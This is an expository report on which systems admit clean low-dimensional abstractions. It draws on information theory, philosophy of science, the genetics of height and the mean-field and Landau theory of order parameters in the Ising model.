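# Which Systems Admit Clean Low-Dimensional Abstractions? The Analogy with Order Parameters and Critical Points

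## What is a clean low-dimensional abstraction?

A clean low-dimensional abstraction describes a large system with a small set of quantities while keeping nearly all the information needed for a stated class of predictions. Temperature, pressure and volume describe a gas in this way, and magnetisation does the same for a block of iron. Physicists call magnetisation an order parameter because it is zero in one phase and non-zero in another. Other large systems seem to need almost as many variables as they have parts. Researchers in statistical physics, information theory and the philosophy of science study what separates the two groups. Much of the discussion concerns critical points, the settings of temperature or some other control at which a system passes continuously from one phase to another.

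### The basic terms, from a gas

A microstate is a full specification of every part of a system at one moment. Four litres of air at room temperature contain about 10^23 molecules. If we treat each molecule as a point, the microstate of this air is a list of about 6 × 10^23 numbers, with three position coordinates and three velocity components per molecule. A macrovariable is a quantity computed from the microstate that discards most of its detail. For example, the temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and a vast number of microstates have the same temperature.

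Information theory can measure how much information a macrovariable keeps. The entropy H(X) of a variable X is the average number of bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to determine its value. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left in X once Y is known. For example, learning that a fair die landed on an even number reduces the possibilities from six to three, so the die's face and its parity share exactly one bit.

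A sufficient statistic f(X) is a function that keeps all the information the data X contain about a chosen target Y, so that I(f(X);Y) = I(X;Y). For example, if a dilute gas is in thermal equilibrium with an oven, the oven's temperature can be estimated from a list of molecular speeds. The total kinetic energy of the listed molecules, together with their number, contains all the information the list has about the temperature.

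The correlation length is the distance over which fluctuations in one place still predict fluctuations in another. In ordinary air it is so short that a chance surplus of molecules at one spot barely helps predict the density a micrometre away.

Closure, finally, is the property that a set of macrovariables predicts its own future about as well as the microstate would. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, illustrate its absence with a particle moving at constant velocity. Its present position alone does not fix its next position, because the last two positions both matter. Add the velocity to the description and the past becomes redundant. Pressure, volume and temperature have this property for an ideal gas near equilibrium: no record of their earlier values improves a forecast based on the present ones. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, write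 the condition as an equation. If X is the microscopic process and Z the macroscopic one computed from it, Z is informationally closed when

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for every length of future. Microscopic knowledge then adds nothing to the prediction of Z.

### Few variables, few parameters, few bits

"Low-dimensional" can mean three things, and an argument that establishes one is often taken to establish another. A few variables may be enough to summarize the system's present state. The theory of the system may need few adjustable parameters, which are constants that have to be measured or fitted. Or only a few bits of information may still matter far away in space or time.

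A theory can have few parameters but many state variables. If a gas is modeled as a box of identical hard spheres, the theory has two parameters, the mass and the diameter of a sphere, but the state still has 6 × 10^23 coordinates. Fluid dynamics is an intermediate case. It needs a viscosity and a handful of other constants, and its state is a density, a temperature and a velocity at every point of the fluid. The opposite combination also occurs. McKenzie (2025) points out in *Emergence* that density, temperature and the equation of state completely describe the equilibrium state of a liquid, and that at this level the liquid is arguably simpler than a single proton in the theory of quarks. The liquid's state has two variables, but the equation of state is a whole function, and the most accurate versions for real fluids contain dozens of fitted coefficients.

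Descriptions can also be compared by how many bits they take. Shalizi and Moore consider one cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, where the only macrovariable that fluctuates is the internal energy. Specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits. Over a millisecond the dynamics add 4.4 bits of uncertainty, which leaves 28.9 bits that affect the future. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10^20 bits. Shalizi and Moore compare the two levels by the fraction of their information that affects the future, which is 0.87 for the energy over a millisecond and about 0.5 for the microstate over a nanosecond. The comparison favours the microstate because its time step is a million times shorter, and over a millisecond its fraction would be essentially zero.

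A description with few variables may still carry no lasting information. Shalizi and Moore observe that if someone reads the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas at standard temperature once a year, this year's readings are worthless for predicting next year's. The online post *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* considers an isolated gas of colliding billiard balls, in which the dynamics amplify any small uncertainty about the initial conditions until most predictions are as uncertain as they can be. Energy, however, stays predictable far into the future because collisions conserve it. The cases differ because a gas held at a fixed temperature exchanges energy with its surroundings, so whether energy carries lasting information depends on whether the container's walls let heat through.

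Nor does little information at a distance imply a simple object close up. John Wentworth's essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* builds a definition of abstraction on this point. An astronomer who predicts the sun's path treats other stars as point masses, since only a star's total mass and the location of its centre of mass matter from so far off. Someone who wants to model the star's interior needs a great deal more. In the same way, a person who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the voltages in the processor, because nothing more than a few microns away depends on them except through the numbers they encode. Wentworth's formal requirement is that the summary keep all the information in a variable that is relevant to variables outside its neighbourhood, after averaging over everything nearby. In the terms above, the summary is a sufficient statistic for what is far away.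 (Natural latents, a later and stricter notion, add the demand that different parts of the system each reveal the same summary.)

### Four tests

In this report, an abstraction is clean if it combines four properties that are of little use alone: it is small, it is closed, it still holds when microscopic details change, and its error is small for the predictions it is used to make.

A summary can be small and closed and still be uninformative. Shalizi and Moore give the example of lumping every possible microstate into a single macrostate. The prediction that the system will be in that macrostate tomorrow is always correct but useless. Rosas and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which the summary is a component of the system that is pure noise, independent at every moment. This summary satisfies the equation for closure exactly, because neither the macroscopic past nor the microscopic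 past predicts it at all. Closure is therefore informative only once someone has specified what the summary is supposed to predict.

A failure of closure can also show which variables are missing. A piece of iron's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to earlier, so the present field alone is not a closed description. Adding the present magnetisation closes it, and the earlier fields are no longer needed. Shalizi and Moore generalise this into a procedure that starts with whatever can be observed, checks whether the past helps predict the future once the present is known, and adds variables until it does not. They prove that any starting set of observables has a unique coarsest description of this kind, but not that the description is small or that the added variables can be measured.

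*Stability, Emergence and Part-Whole-Reduction* (Hüttemann, Kühn and Terzidis, 2013) distinguishes two strengths of the test of survival. Actual stability means that the macroscopic behaviour stays the same while the microstate changes from moment to moment, as happens in any gas. Counterfactual stability means that the behaviour would stay the same if the parts or their interactions were different. For example, each atom in a magnet might interact with its second-nearest neighbours as well as its nearest ones, with the nearest-neighbour force scaled down to compensate.

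Hüttemann and colleagues' simulation of a simple magnet shows the magnetisation becoming stable as the system grows. Each atom is a "spin" that points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours on a cubic lattice. With 8 spins, the magnetisation has no stable value. With 27, it is usually near +0.83 or −0.83 but flips quickly between them. With 125, the flips are about 10^-8 seconds apart in real time, and with 262,144, they estimate that the magnetisation would keep its direction for several years. Magnetisation is defined the same way in all four magnets, but this macrovariable is a good summary only of the largest.

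The error also depends on the system's size. When the parts are independent or only weakly dependent, fluctuations in an average shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of parts. A cubic millimetre of gas at ordinary temperature and pressure holds about 2.7 × 10^16 molecules, so the typical relative fluctuation is roughly six parts in a billion, too small for an ordinary gauge to register.

Whether an error counts as small depends on the question. Shalizi and Moore list several descriptions of the same gas: bulk quantities for the whole vessel, local densities, and, finer still, the number of molecules in each small range of position and velocity. An engineer who wants the force on a piston needs the bulk quantities. They are useless for forecasting how a draught will move through the vessel, but the local densities are about right for that. Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred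 questions" and conclude that the observer chooses what to predict, and the dynamics then determine which variables the prediction requires.

Calling a system "low-dimensional" is therefore incomplete without naming the predictions and the tolerance. Abstraction is still not a matter of taste, because for most questions about most systems, nothing guarantees that a few variables will be enough. Even a very good abstraction can fail when the question changes. One reader of Wentworth's essay gave the example of row hammer, a fault in which rapid access to one row of computer memory disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits in them. Most programmers never need to think about the voltages, but an attacker who exploits row hammer relies on them.

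### Fodor's puzzle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor found it mysterious that short sets of variables exist at all. The "special sciences", his term for every science other than fundamental physics, contain many dependable generalisations. Yet the things they describe consist of particles engaged in what *Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1997) calls "unimaginably complicated to-ings and fro-ings of bits and pieces", which somehow converge on stable large-scale properties. Fodor asked, "So then, why is there anything except physics?" and admitted that he did not even know how to think about the answer.

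In *Why is there anything except physics?*, Loewer (2009) traces the difficulty to three claims that Fodor held together: everything the special sciences study consists of microphysical things, the laws of microphysics are complete in their own domain, and some special sciences have laws that do not reduce to those of physics. Fodor's example of such a law is Gresham's law, which says that people hoard good money when bad money enters circulation. Money can be gold, paper or an electronic record, and a payment can be a cheque or a spoken promise, so the physical processes that obey the law have almost nothing physical in common, and it is hard to see what makes them all conform.

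Fodor himself held that the laws of the special sciences are basic facts, in addition to those of physics. Loewer objects that such laws would make no difference. Two worlds could have identical physical facts and laws, with Gresham's law as a further, irreducible law in only one of them. People in both worlds would hoard gold on the same occasions, and would have hoarded it under the same altered circumstances, as long as those circumstances are physically possible. Loewer concludes that any answer to the puzzle must lie in the fundamental laws of physics and the arrangement of physical facts. The argument is persuasive about where to look for an answer, but it does not explain the regularities themselves.

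*Autonomy generalised* argues that microscopic details matter so little to the daily practice of the special sciences because they are conditionally irrelevant. This is close to closure, the condition that the microstate adds nothing once the macrovariables are given. It explains why an economist can ignore physics, but Fodor could still ask why the world contains variables with that property.

Hüttemann and colleagues give a partial physical explanation of clean abstractions. They argue that macrovariables are stable because they average over enormous numbers of components. Away from a critical point the correlation length is short, so large blocks of matter are nearly independent of one another and their averages barely fluctuate. Other philosophers, especially Robert Batterman, had based their explanations on critical points, where very different materials behave identically. Hüttemann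 and colleagues consider averaging the more general explanation, because critical behavior occurs only in a narrow range of conditions, whereas gases and magnets have stable macrovariables almost everywhere.

Averaging explains the steadiness of a gas well, but it does not pick out the few averages that predict one another's future, because any average over weakly dependent parts is steady. Shalizi and Moore concede a related point when they ask why temperature is a good macrovariable for almost everything and answer that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody knows. Averaging also requires the dependence between parts to weaken quickly with distance. This condition can fail when people hoard gold, since they do so partly because they see others hoarding it.

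## How do laws with a few variables differ from systems spread over many?

In *Science and Complexity*, Weaver (1948) sorted scientific problems into three classes by how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another. Problems of simplicity, such as predicting the path of one ball across a billiard table, have two variables, or at most three or four. The billiard problem becomes unmanageable with ten or fifteen balls, but it is easy again with millions of balls on a large table if one asks only about averages, such as how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second. Weaver called this disorganised complexity because the averages are reliable only if the balls move haphazardly. The method works even when nobody understands the individual events. For example, a life insurance company can predict how many clients will die in a year without being able to foresee any particular client's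 death.

Weaver's remaining class, organised complexity, contains problems in which many factors depend on one another. His examples include ageing, the price of wheat and why an evening primrose opens when it does. These problems often have many variables too, but Weaver stressed that the organisation matters more than the number.

Suppose that each of the insurance company's clients has a 1% chance of dying in a given year. With 10,000 independent clients, the company expects 100 deaths, with a typical error of about 10%. With a million clients, the error falls to 1%. Now suppose that an occasional epidemic makes the deaths slightly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.001 between any two clients. The typical error is then 33% with 10,000 clients and still 31% with a million, so adding clients barely helps. Adding a variable for the severity of the epidemic might help more, because if the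 epidemic causes all of the correlation, the deaths are independent once its severity is known. Simple averages therefore fail for organised complexity, but a short summary of another kind may still work.

### What a physical law leaves out

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), the physicist Eugene Wigner observed that physics would be impossible without phenomena that are "independent of all but a manageably small set of conditions". For example, two rocks dropped together from the same height land together in any weather, whoever drops them. Part of this simplicity comes from choosing what to study. Galileo restricted his observations to fairly heavy objects, for which air resistance hardly matters. Engineers go further and build machines, such as radars, in which they know all the relevant variables.

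However, selection does not explain the accuracy of the laws. Newton could verify his law of gravitation to only about 4%, but later physicists found it accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a percent. Wigner thought this had no rational explanation.

He also pointed out how little the laws cover. F = ma gives a body's acceleration, the second derivative of its position, once the forces are known. No similarly simple formula gives the positions and velocities themselves, so physicists treat these as initial conditions and have to measure them. As with the gas of hard spheres, a short law is therefore not evidence that the system it governs has a short description.

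### F = ma and the grammar of English

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, took up Wigner's theme and drew the opposite lesson for the study of language. They contrasted formulas such as F = ma with a grammar of English that runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. They concluded that people who study language should stop looking for elegant theories and use very large collections of data instead.

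Halevy and colleagues' main evidence was machine translation as of 2009. Early systems had relied on elaborate rules of grammar and meaning. By then, systems consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases, and designers added general rules only where these helped, as with dates and numbers. They also described an algorithm that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The algorithm did poorly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but well when it had millions. They warned against discarding rare events, because individually rare events can be frequent when taken together.

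The contrast with F = ma is smaller than it looks, because the formula does not specify the forces. To find the forces in a real bridge, an engineer needs the measured properties of steel and concrete, and reference books on material properties also run to thousands of pages. It would be fairer to compare F = ma with an equally general principle of language, if there is one, and the grammar with the reference books. Still, a physicist can answer many questions without the reference books, whereas a translator can do very little without a vocabulary.

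### Two meanings of "distributed"

People call a system distributed in two senses that are easy to confuse. A system has distributed causes if many things contribute to its behaviour and none of them matters much alone. The pressure of a gas has distributed causes because some 10^23 molecules contribute to it, but one number summarises their effect. A system is irreducibly distributed if every accurate summary of it needs many variables. A telephone directory is irreducibly distributed for someone who wants to look up arbitrary subscribers, because the numbers follow no useful pattern and can't be recorded in anything much shorter than the directory.

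A long list of causes does not show that a system is irreducibly distributed. Human height has one of the longest lists compiled.

### Height as a sum of small effects

In the early twentieth century, geneticists disagreed about how traits such as height are inherited. As *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts, the followers of Gregor Mendel studied single genes with distinct, separate outcomes, and their opponents, the biometricians, objected that height varies continuously. The statistician R. A. Fisher settled the dispute in 1918 with what geneticists now call the infinitesimal model, in which very many genes each have a very small effect and the effects add up:

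G = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a genetic variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), β is the effect of each copy on height, and G is the person's genetic score. If a single variant mattered and half of all gene copies carried it, people would have one of three heights, in the proportions 1:2:1. Two such variants with equal effects would give five heights, in the proportions 1:4:6:4:1. Ten would give 21, and differences in nutrition and illness would blur the steps between them. As the number of variants grows and each effect shrinks, the distribution of G approaches a bell curve.

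The score also has a kind of closure. In the infinitesimal model, a child's expected score is the average of its parents' scores, and the spread around that average is the same for all couples who are neither inbred nor related to each other. Knowing the parents' entire genomes therefore wouldn't improve a forecast of the child's score based on their scores alone. Animal breeders relied on this for decades without identifying the genes involved.

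Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, pooled 281 studies with 5.4 million participants, about three quarters of them of mainly European ancestry. They tested about 1.4 million single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions where people differ by one letter of DNA, and found 12,111 with independent associations with height. These SNPs lie in 7,209 segments that together cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, these segments account for practically all the variation in height that the common SNPs they tested can explain.

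Yengo and colleagues then added up the effects to give each person a score, and compared the scores with the actual heights of people outside the original analysis. Among those of European ancestry, the 12,111-SNP score explained 40% of the variance in height, and a score using about 1.1 million SNPs explained 45%. The average height of a person's two parents explained 44%, and combining the parental average with either score raised the figure to about 55%. The 12,111-SNP score also explained about a third of the variance between siblings, so it does not merely reflect differences in family background.

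Any formula that predicts height reduces the 12,111 SNPs to one number, but the formula itself could have been complicated. With three possible values per SNP, there are about 10^5,778 genotypes, and in principle each could have its own expected height, unrelated to the others. The additive formula replaces a table of all those heights with 12,111 weights. Allowing a separate interaction for every pair of SNPs would add 73 million more. For predicting height, then, the state of the system is one variable, but the theory needs thousands of fitted parameters.

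### Why so many genes?

In 2017, Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an explanation called the omnigenic model, which divides genes into core and peripheral genes. *Twelve years of GWAS discoveries for osteoporosis and related traits* defines a core gene as one whose product affects the trait directly, without first changing the activity of another gene. A peripheral gene affects the trait only by regulating core genes. Boyle, Li and Pritchard argued that a cell's regulatory networks are so interconnected that nearly every gene active in a relevant tissue has some effect on the core genes.

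Peripheral genes can then together matter more than core genes because there are so many of them. According to *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions*, active genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. If each peripheral gene contributed a twentieth as much variance as a core gene, the peripheral genes would contribute about five times as much in total as the core genes. The model also assumes that the expected value of the trait depends linearly on the activity of each core gene, which fits the success of additive scores. The effects of small disturbances to a smooth system are usually close to additive, because the terms that multiply the disturbances together are even smaller.

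The results of Yengo and colleagues support a moderate version of this model better than an extreme one. The thousands of associated SNPs cluster near one another and near genes whose mutations cause skeletal growth disorders, and almost four fifths of the genome lies outside the 7,209 segments. The distinction between core and peripheral genes is also hard to test. A recent review, *Inherited and somatic components in the pathogenetics of common diseases*, lists the lack of objective criteria for separating the two among the model's unsolved problems.

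### Where the additive score fails

The score transfers badly between populations. It explains 40% of the variance in people of European ancestry but only about 10–20% in people of other ancestries. Among participants of African ancestry, a score built from 453 SNPs found in African-ancestry samples explained 8.5% of the variance, while one built from 9,863 SNPs found in European-ancestry samples explained 5.9% in one test group and 7.0% in another.

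The variants' effects seem to be similar across ancestries. Yengo and colleagues attribute most of the loss to differences in how common the variants are and in linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of neighbouring variants to be inherited together. A SNP in the score is often only a marker that people usually inherit along with the variant that affects growth. In a population with a different history, the two may occur together less often, which makes the marker's weight wrong. The additive form may still hold in a new population, but it needs different weights.

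The score also misses rare mutations with large effects. The densest cluster of associations, 25 SNPs, lies near the gene *ACAN*, in which some mutations cause short stature. For a person with such a mutation, the height predicted from common variants can be far too high. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that roughly 80% of variation in height is heritable, and the best score explains much less than that, partly because it misses these mutations. The score is of little use to a doctor who wants to change how a child grows, because many different combinations of variants, acting through different tissues, can produce the same value.

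### Counting the variables

A natural measure of how distributed a system is would be the smallest number of variables that predicts a stated quantity to a fixed accuracy. Researchers often estimate this number by splitting the system's variation into modes, which are patterns in which many parts vary together. The first mode accounts for as much of the variance as possible, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The list of the modes' variances is called a spectrum, and its shape determines how many modes are needed.

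Suppose the variance of mode k is proportional to 2^-k. The first n modes then hold a fraction 1 − 2^-n of the total, so four modes hold 93.75%. Now suppose there are 10,000 modes and the variance of mode k is proportional to 1/k. The terms 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000 add up to about 9.79. The first n terms add up to roughly ln n + 0.577, so it takes about 3,760 modes to reach 8.81, which is 90% of the total.

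There is a wide range between these two spectra and beyond them. For 10,000 modes, the numbers are:

| Variance of mode k | Modes for 90% of variance | Modes for 99% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-k | 4 | 7 |
| 1/k² | 6 | 60 |
| 1/k^1.5 | 51 | about 1,900 |
| 1/k | about 3,760 | about 9,070 |
| equal for all modes | 9,000 | 9,900 |

The tolerance matters most for spectra in the middle of the range. A system with a 1/k² spectrum looks low-dimensional if 90% is enough, but much less so if 99% is required. The total number of modes also matters. With a million modes instead of 10,000, the 2^-k spectrum still needs only four modes to reach 90%, while the 1/k spectrum needs about 237,000.

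Real cases are scattered along this range, including the spectra neuroscientists have measured in brain activity. Slides that accompany *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* show a very steep example, in which the strongest mode is about 5,000 times as strong as the second, and the second about 600 times as strong as the third. Language is nearer the other end. Under Zipf's law, an empirical rule, the k-th most common word in a long text appears roughly 1/k times as often as the most common one. If a language had 10,000 words and followed this rule exactly, a program that recognized only the 3,760 most common would miss one word in ten of running text. Halevy and colleagues described this difficulty with rare events.

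Wentworth also claims in his slides that short summaries must be fairly common, since science could not otherwise work as it does. Wigner's remarks about Galileo weaken this argument. Scientists look for phenomena that depend on few conditions, so their success shows that such phenomena exist in useful numbers, but not that a system picked at random is likely to depend on few conditions.

Variance is also an imperfect guide to importance. Waves account for most of a ship's motion from minute to minute, but a small, steady turn of the rudder determines which port it reaches. Counting modes is most useful for reconstructing the system's whole state.

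### Could the right concepts be missing?

A system can seem to need many variables only because nobody has found the right ones. Weaver allowed for this when he wrote that the important quantities in living things may have "eluded identification or measurement". His examples of organised complexity included the question of what a gene is. Five years later James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, and by the late 1960s biologists had a 64-entry table showing how DNA encodes proteins.

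In an older case from astronomy, Ptolemy described the planets' paths with epicycles, circles that move on other circles. Wigner counted this among the false theories that still gave accurate results. A planet moves around an ellipse at a varying speed, and reproducing this motion exactly with steady circular motions would take infinitely many circles. The ellipse itself needs two numbers, one for its size and one for its shape, so the long list of circles came from the choice to build the motion out of circles.

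Counting modes can mislead in the same way. In a row of 10,000 lamps where exactly one is lit at any moment, each equally often, the position of the lit lamp describes the whole row, so one variable is enough. But the modes all have the same variance, so it takes 9,000 of them to account for 90% of the total. Modes are weighted sums of the lamps' brightnesses, and no linear combination of a few such sums can reproduce the whole row.

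Similarly, the tables of phrases once used in machine translation missed regularities that a better description could exploit. Halevy and colleagues expected that abstract representations with no counterpart in ordinary words would be hard to learn and would lose information. Within a decade, neural networks that learn such representations had largely replaced the tables. The networks still have millions or billions of parameters, though, so their success did not bring the description of English much closer to a law with a few variables, such as F = ma.

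The clearest evidence that a concept was missing is a new variable that, once measured, leaves the many old ones unable to improve the prediction. For example, the insurance clients' deaths became independent once the company knew how severe the epidemic was. A proof is the clearest evidence that no such concept exists. Someone who wants the whole record of 10,000 fair coin tosses needs 10,000 bits, and no new concept can shorten it, because the tosses are independent. Researchers have made related arguments about glasses and about computations that have no shortcut.

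For most systems, neither kind of evidence is available, so it helps to measure how the number of variables needed grows with the system's size. The comparison should include methods that can find variables other than weighted sums, such as the position of the lit lamp. Steady growth under the best available methods suggests that the system is irreducibly distributed, but doesn't prove it, because all the methods may have missed the same short description.

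A missing concept may well simplify the path from genes to height, but it is unlikely to shorten the list of genetic causes by much, because variants on different chromosomes pass from parent to child independently. The list is probably not long merely because height combines several simpler processes, each of which depends on few genes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* considers this explanation and finds it insufficient, because even the level of urate in the blood, a much simpler trait than height, depends on a very large number of variants.

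## How does an order parameter stand in for many variables?

Once we know the magnetisation of a magnet, its distant atoms are nearly independent, much as the insurance company's clients were once we knew the severity of the epidemic. Physicists usually demonstrate this with the Ising model, the kind of magnet that Hüttemann and colleagues simulated. Each spin σ on the model's lattice is either +1 (up) or −1 (down), and two neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way.

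A configuration is one complete assignment of values to the spins, and its energy is

E = −J × (sum of σᵢσⱼ over all pairs of neighbours) − H × (sum of σᵢ over all spins)

where J is the strength of the interaction and H is the external magnetic field. In equilibrium, the probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the temperature in units of energy. When T is much larger than J, the energy differences barely matter and the spins point almost at random. When T is much smaller, nearly all of them agree. The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins, so it lies between −1 and +1. An exact calculation has to add up contributions from every configuration, and a cube with ten spins along each edge already has 2^1000 of them, or about 10^301.

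### One equation for all the spins

Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss avoided this sum with an approximation that physicists call mean-field theory. Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, applies it to the Ising model and starts with a single spin. If the spin is alone in a field H, its two states have probabilities proportional to e^(H/T) and e^(−H/T), so its average value is

(e^(H/T) − e^(−H/T)) / (e^(H/T) + e^(−H/T)) = tanh(H/T).

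A spin inside a magnet also has z neighbours, which act on it like a field equal to J times their sum. The approximation replaces each neighbour with its average value, m. Without an external field, the spin is then in an effective field zJm, and its average value is tanh(zJm/T). But this spin is no different from its neighbours, so its average must also be m. With Tc as shorthand for zJ, this gives

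m = tanh(m Tc/T).

The equation can be solved by repeated substitution. At half of Tc, starting with m = 1 on the right-hand side gives 0.964 on the left. Putting 0.964 back in gives 0.959, the next round gives 0.958, and the values settle at about 0.96. At 0.9 Tc the solution is about 0.53, and at 0.99 Tc it is about 0.17. At Tc and above, the only solution is zero.

The curve tanh(m Tc/T) leaves the origin with slope Tc/T and then flattens. Below Tc, this slope is greater than one, so the curve rises above the straight line m and crosses it again at a positive value of m and, by symmetry, at the corresponding negative value. At or above Tc, the curve meets the line only at zero. Zero is still a solution below Tc, but it is unstable because even the smallest surplus of up spins creates an effective field that turns more spins up.

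In this approximation, the magnetisation contains all the information that distant spins carry about one another. At half of Tc, each spin matches the majority direction with probability (1 + 0.96)/2, or 98%. The majority direction is equally likely to be up or down. Someone who doesn't know which it is can predict a spin correctly about 96% of the time by looking at another spin far away. Once they know the majority direction, looking at the distant spin doesn't improve the prediction.

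In a real magnet, nearby spins have correlations that m does not capture. Mean-field theory ignores them, which can cause serious errors. Its equation predicts a transition in a chain of spins, where each spin has two neighbours, but Kadanoff notes that the Ising model has no transition in fewer than two dimensions. The equation also predicts that m shrinks as the square root of the distance from Tc, but the measured power is closer to one third. Renormalisation later explained this discrepancy.

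### Landau's expansion

In 1937 Lev Landau showed that the same behaviour follows from symmetry, without a model of the individual spins. He worked with the free energy, which is the energy minus the temperature times the entropy and which takes its lowest possible value in equilibrium. Near Tc the magnetisation is small, so Landau wrote the free energy as a series in powers of m. When there is no external field, turning over every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so m and −m must have the same free energy. The odd powers m and m³ change sign when m does, which rules them out. The first terms left are

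F = F₀ + a m² + b m⁴.

Hohenberg and Krekhov (2014), in *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns*, take b as positive and a as proportional to T − Tc. The lowest point of F satisfies 2am + 4bm³ = 0, so either m = 0 or m² = −a/(2b). Above Tc, a is positive and F has a single valley at m = 0. Below Tc, a is negative and F has a hill at m = 0 between two equally deep valleys at equal and opposite magnetisations.

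For the mean-field Ising model, the coefficients per spin are a = (T − Tc)/2 and b = T/12, which makes it possible to check the expansion against the full equation:

| T/Tc | m from the full equation | m from Landau's expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.73 |

The last value, 1.73, is impossible because the average of spins of ±1 cannot exceed 1. Landau's expansion applies only near the transition.

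Within that neighbourhood, it explains why the theory needs so few parameters. The form of the series depends only on symmetry, and the lattice, the interaction strength and the material's chemistry affect only the values of Tc, a and b. The same form applies to a mixture of two liquids that separate on cooling, with the difference between their concentrations in place of m. It also applies to a fluid near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, with the density minus its critical value as the order parameter.

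Symmetry also affects whether the transition is continuous. When a liquid freezes, no symmetry makes opposite values of the order parameter ψ equivalent, so the free energy can include a cubic term. An example is F = aψ² − 2ψ³ + ψ⁴, where a falls as the liquid cools. At a = 1, F equals ψ²(1 − ψ)², which has equally deep minima at ψ = 0 and ψ = 1. The minimum at 0 is deeper when a is slightly above 1, but the minimum near 1 becomes deeper as soon as a drops below 1. The equilibrium value of ψ therefore jumps from 0 to about 1, which physicists call a first-order transition. A symmetric system can also have a first-order transition if b, the coefficient of ψ⁴, is negative and a positive ψ⁶ term keeps the free energy from falling without limit.

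### Broken symmetry and finite magnets

Flipping every spin in the Ising model leaves its energy unchanged, but a cold magnet points one way. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. Sethna (1992), in *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology*, warns that it is easy to misjudge which state is more symmetric. Water is more symmetric than ice because it is the same in every direction on average, whereas ice looks the same only after certain rotations. A drawing can suggest the opposite, because the atoms in ice sit in neat rows while the molecules in water are jumbled. Freezing breaks the liquid's symmetry, and the order parameter specifies which of the equivalent ordered states the material is in.

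Strictly speaking, a finite Ising magnet never breaks its symmetry. Every configuration has a mirror image with the same energy, so the average magnetisation over all configurations is zero at any temperature. Kadanoff similarly argues that a perfectly sharp transition requires an infinite system, because the free energy of a finite Ising magnet comes from a finite sum of smooth terms and is therefore smooth.

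Physicists were slow to agree on what this meant for real materials. George Uhlenbeck later recalled that participants at a 1937 meeting in Amsterdam voted on whether statistical mechanics could describe the liquid state and split evenly. The modern answer is that a large sample approximates an infinite one extremely well. The transition in an ordinary magnet is rounded too slightly for anyone to notice, and a reversal of the whole magnet takes far too long to matter, as Hüttemann and colleagues' estimate for their largest magnet suggests.

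### How physicists choose an order parameter

Sethna first identifies the broken symmetry, then defines a variable, the order parameter, that labels the different ways of breaking it. For a magnet whose magnetisation can point in any direction, the order parameter is an arrow. In the liquid crystals of a digital watch, long thin molecules line up, but it makes no difference which end of a molecule is up, so the order parameter is a line without an arrowhead. For a crystal, it is the displacement of the atoms from an ideal lattice, where a shift by one whole lattice spacing counts as no shift.

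The choice of average matters because the wrong one can miss the order completely. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins have less energy when they point in opposite directions, so at low temperature up and down spins alternate. The magnetisation is then zero in both the ordered and disordered phases. To detect the order, one has to reverse the sign of every second spin before averaging, which gives what Hohenberg and Krekhov call the staggered magnetisation. It is no harder to calculate than the ordinary magnetisation, but only someone who knows or guesses the pattern would think to calculate it.

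In other cases the guess took decades. Vitaly Ginzburg and Landau proposed in 1950, almost 40 years after superconductivity was discovered, that its order parameter was a complex number. They did not know the microscopic quantities behind it. The order parameter of superfluid helium, which flows without friction, is also a complex number. Nobody can measure it directly, so physicists infer it from its effects on quantities such as the heat capacity.

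In his blog post *Things I don't understand*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2004) complained that the order parameter is "usually divined, as opposed to defined". He asked how one is supposed to deduce it, whether there is any freedom in the choice, and what makes one choice better than another.

Sethna calls the choice of order parameter "an art" and says there is often more than one sensible option. At low temperature, for example, the strength of a magnet's local magnetisation hardly varies, so an arrow of fixed length is the simplest description. Near the transition the magnetisation shrinks to zero, so the arrow's length has to vary too. The better description depends on what the physicist wants to predict.

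Symmetry cannot settle every case either. Liquid and gas have the same symmetry, and a fluid can pass from one to the other without a transition if it is first compressed and then heated. Giorgio Parisi's order parameter for spin glasses, which are magnets with conflicting interactions, is a function rather than a single number. The concept is still changing. APS's *Topological Twist for Phase Transitions* (2025) reports that order parameters can have topological structure, contrary to conventional wisdom.

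### From one average to a field

Most pieces of iron are not noticeably magnetic, even though room temperature is far below iron's critical temperature. Sethna explains that the magnetisation is present at the atomic level but points in different directions in different regions, called domains. The domains' contributions largely cancel, so the average over the whole piece is a poor summary of its state. Physicists therefore use an order-parameter field m(x), which gives the local magnetisation at every point x.

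The magnetisation field has far more variables than the average magnetisation. A cubic centimetre of iron contains about 8.5 × 10^22 atoms. If we divide it into cubes one micrometre across and record three components of magnetisation for each, we get 3 × 10^12 numbers. That is about 28 billion times fewer than the number of atoms, but it is still trillions of variables.

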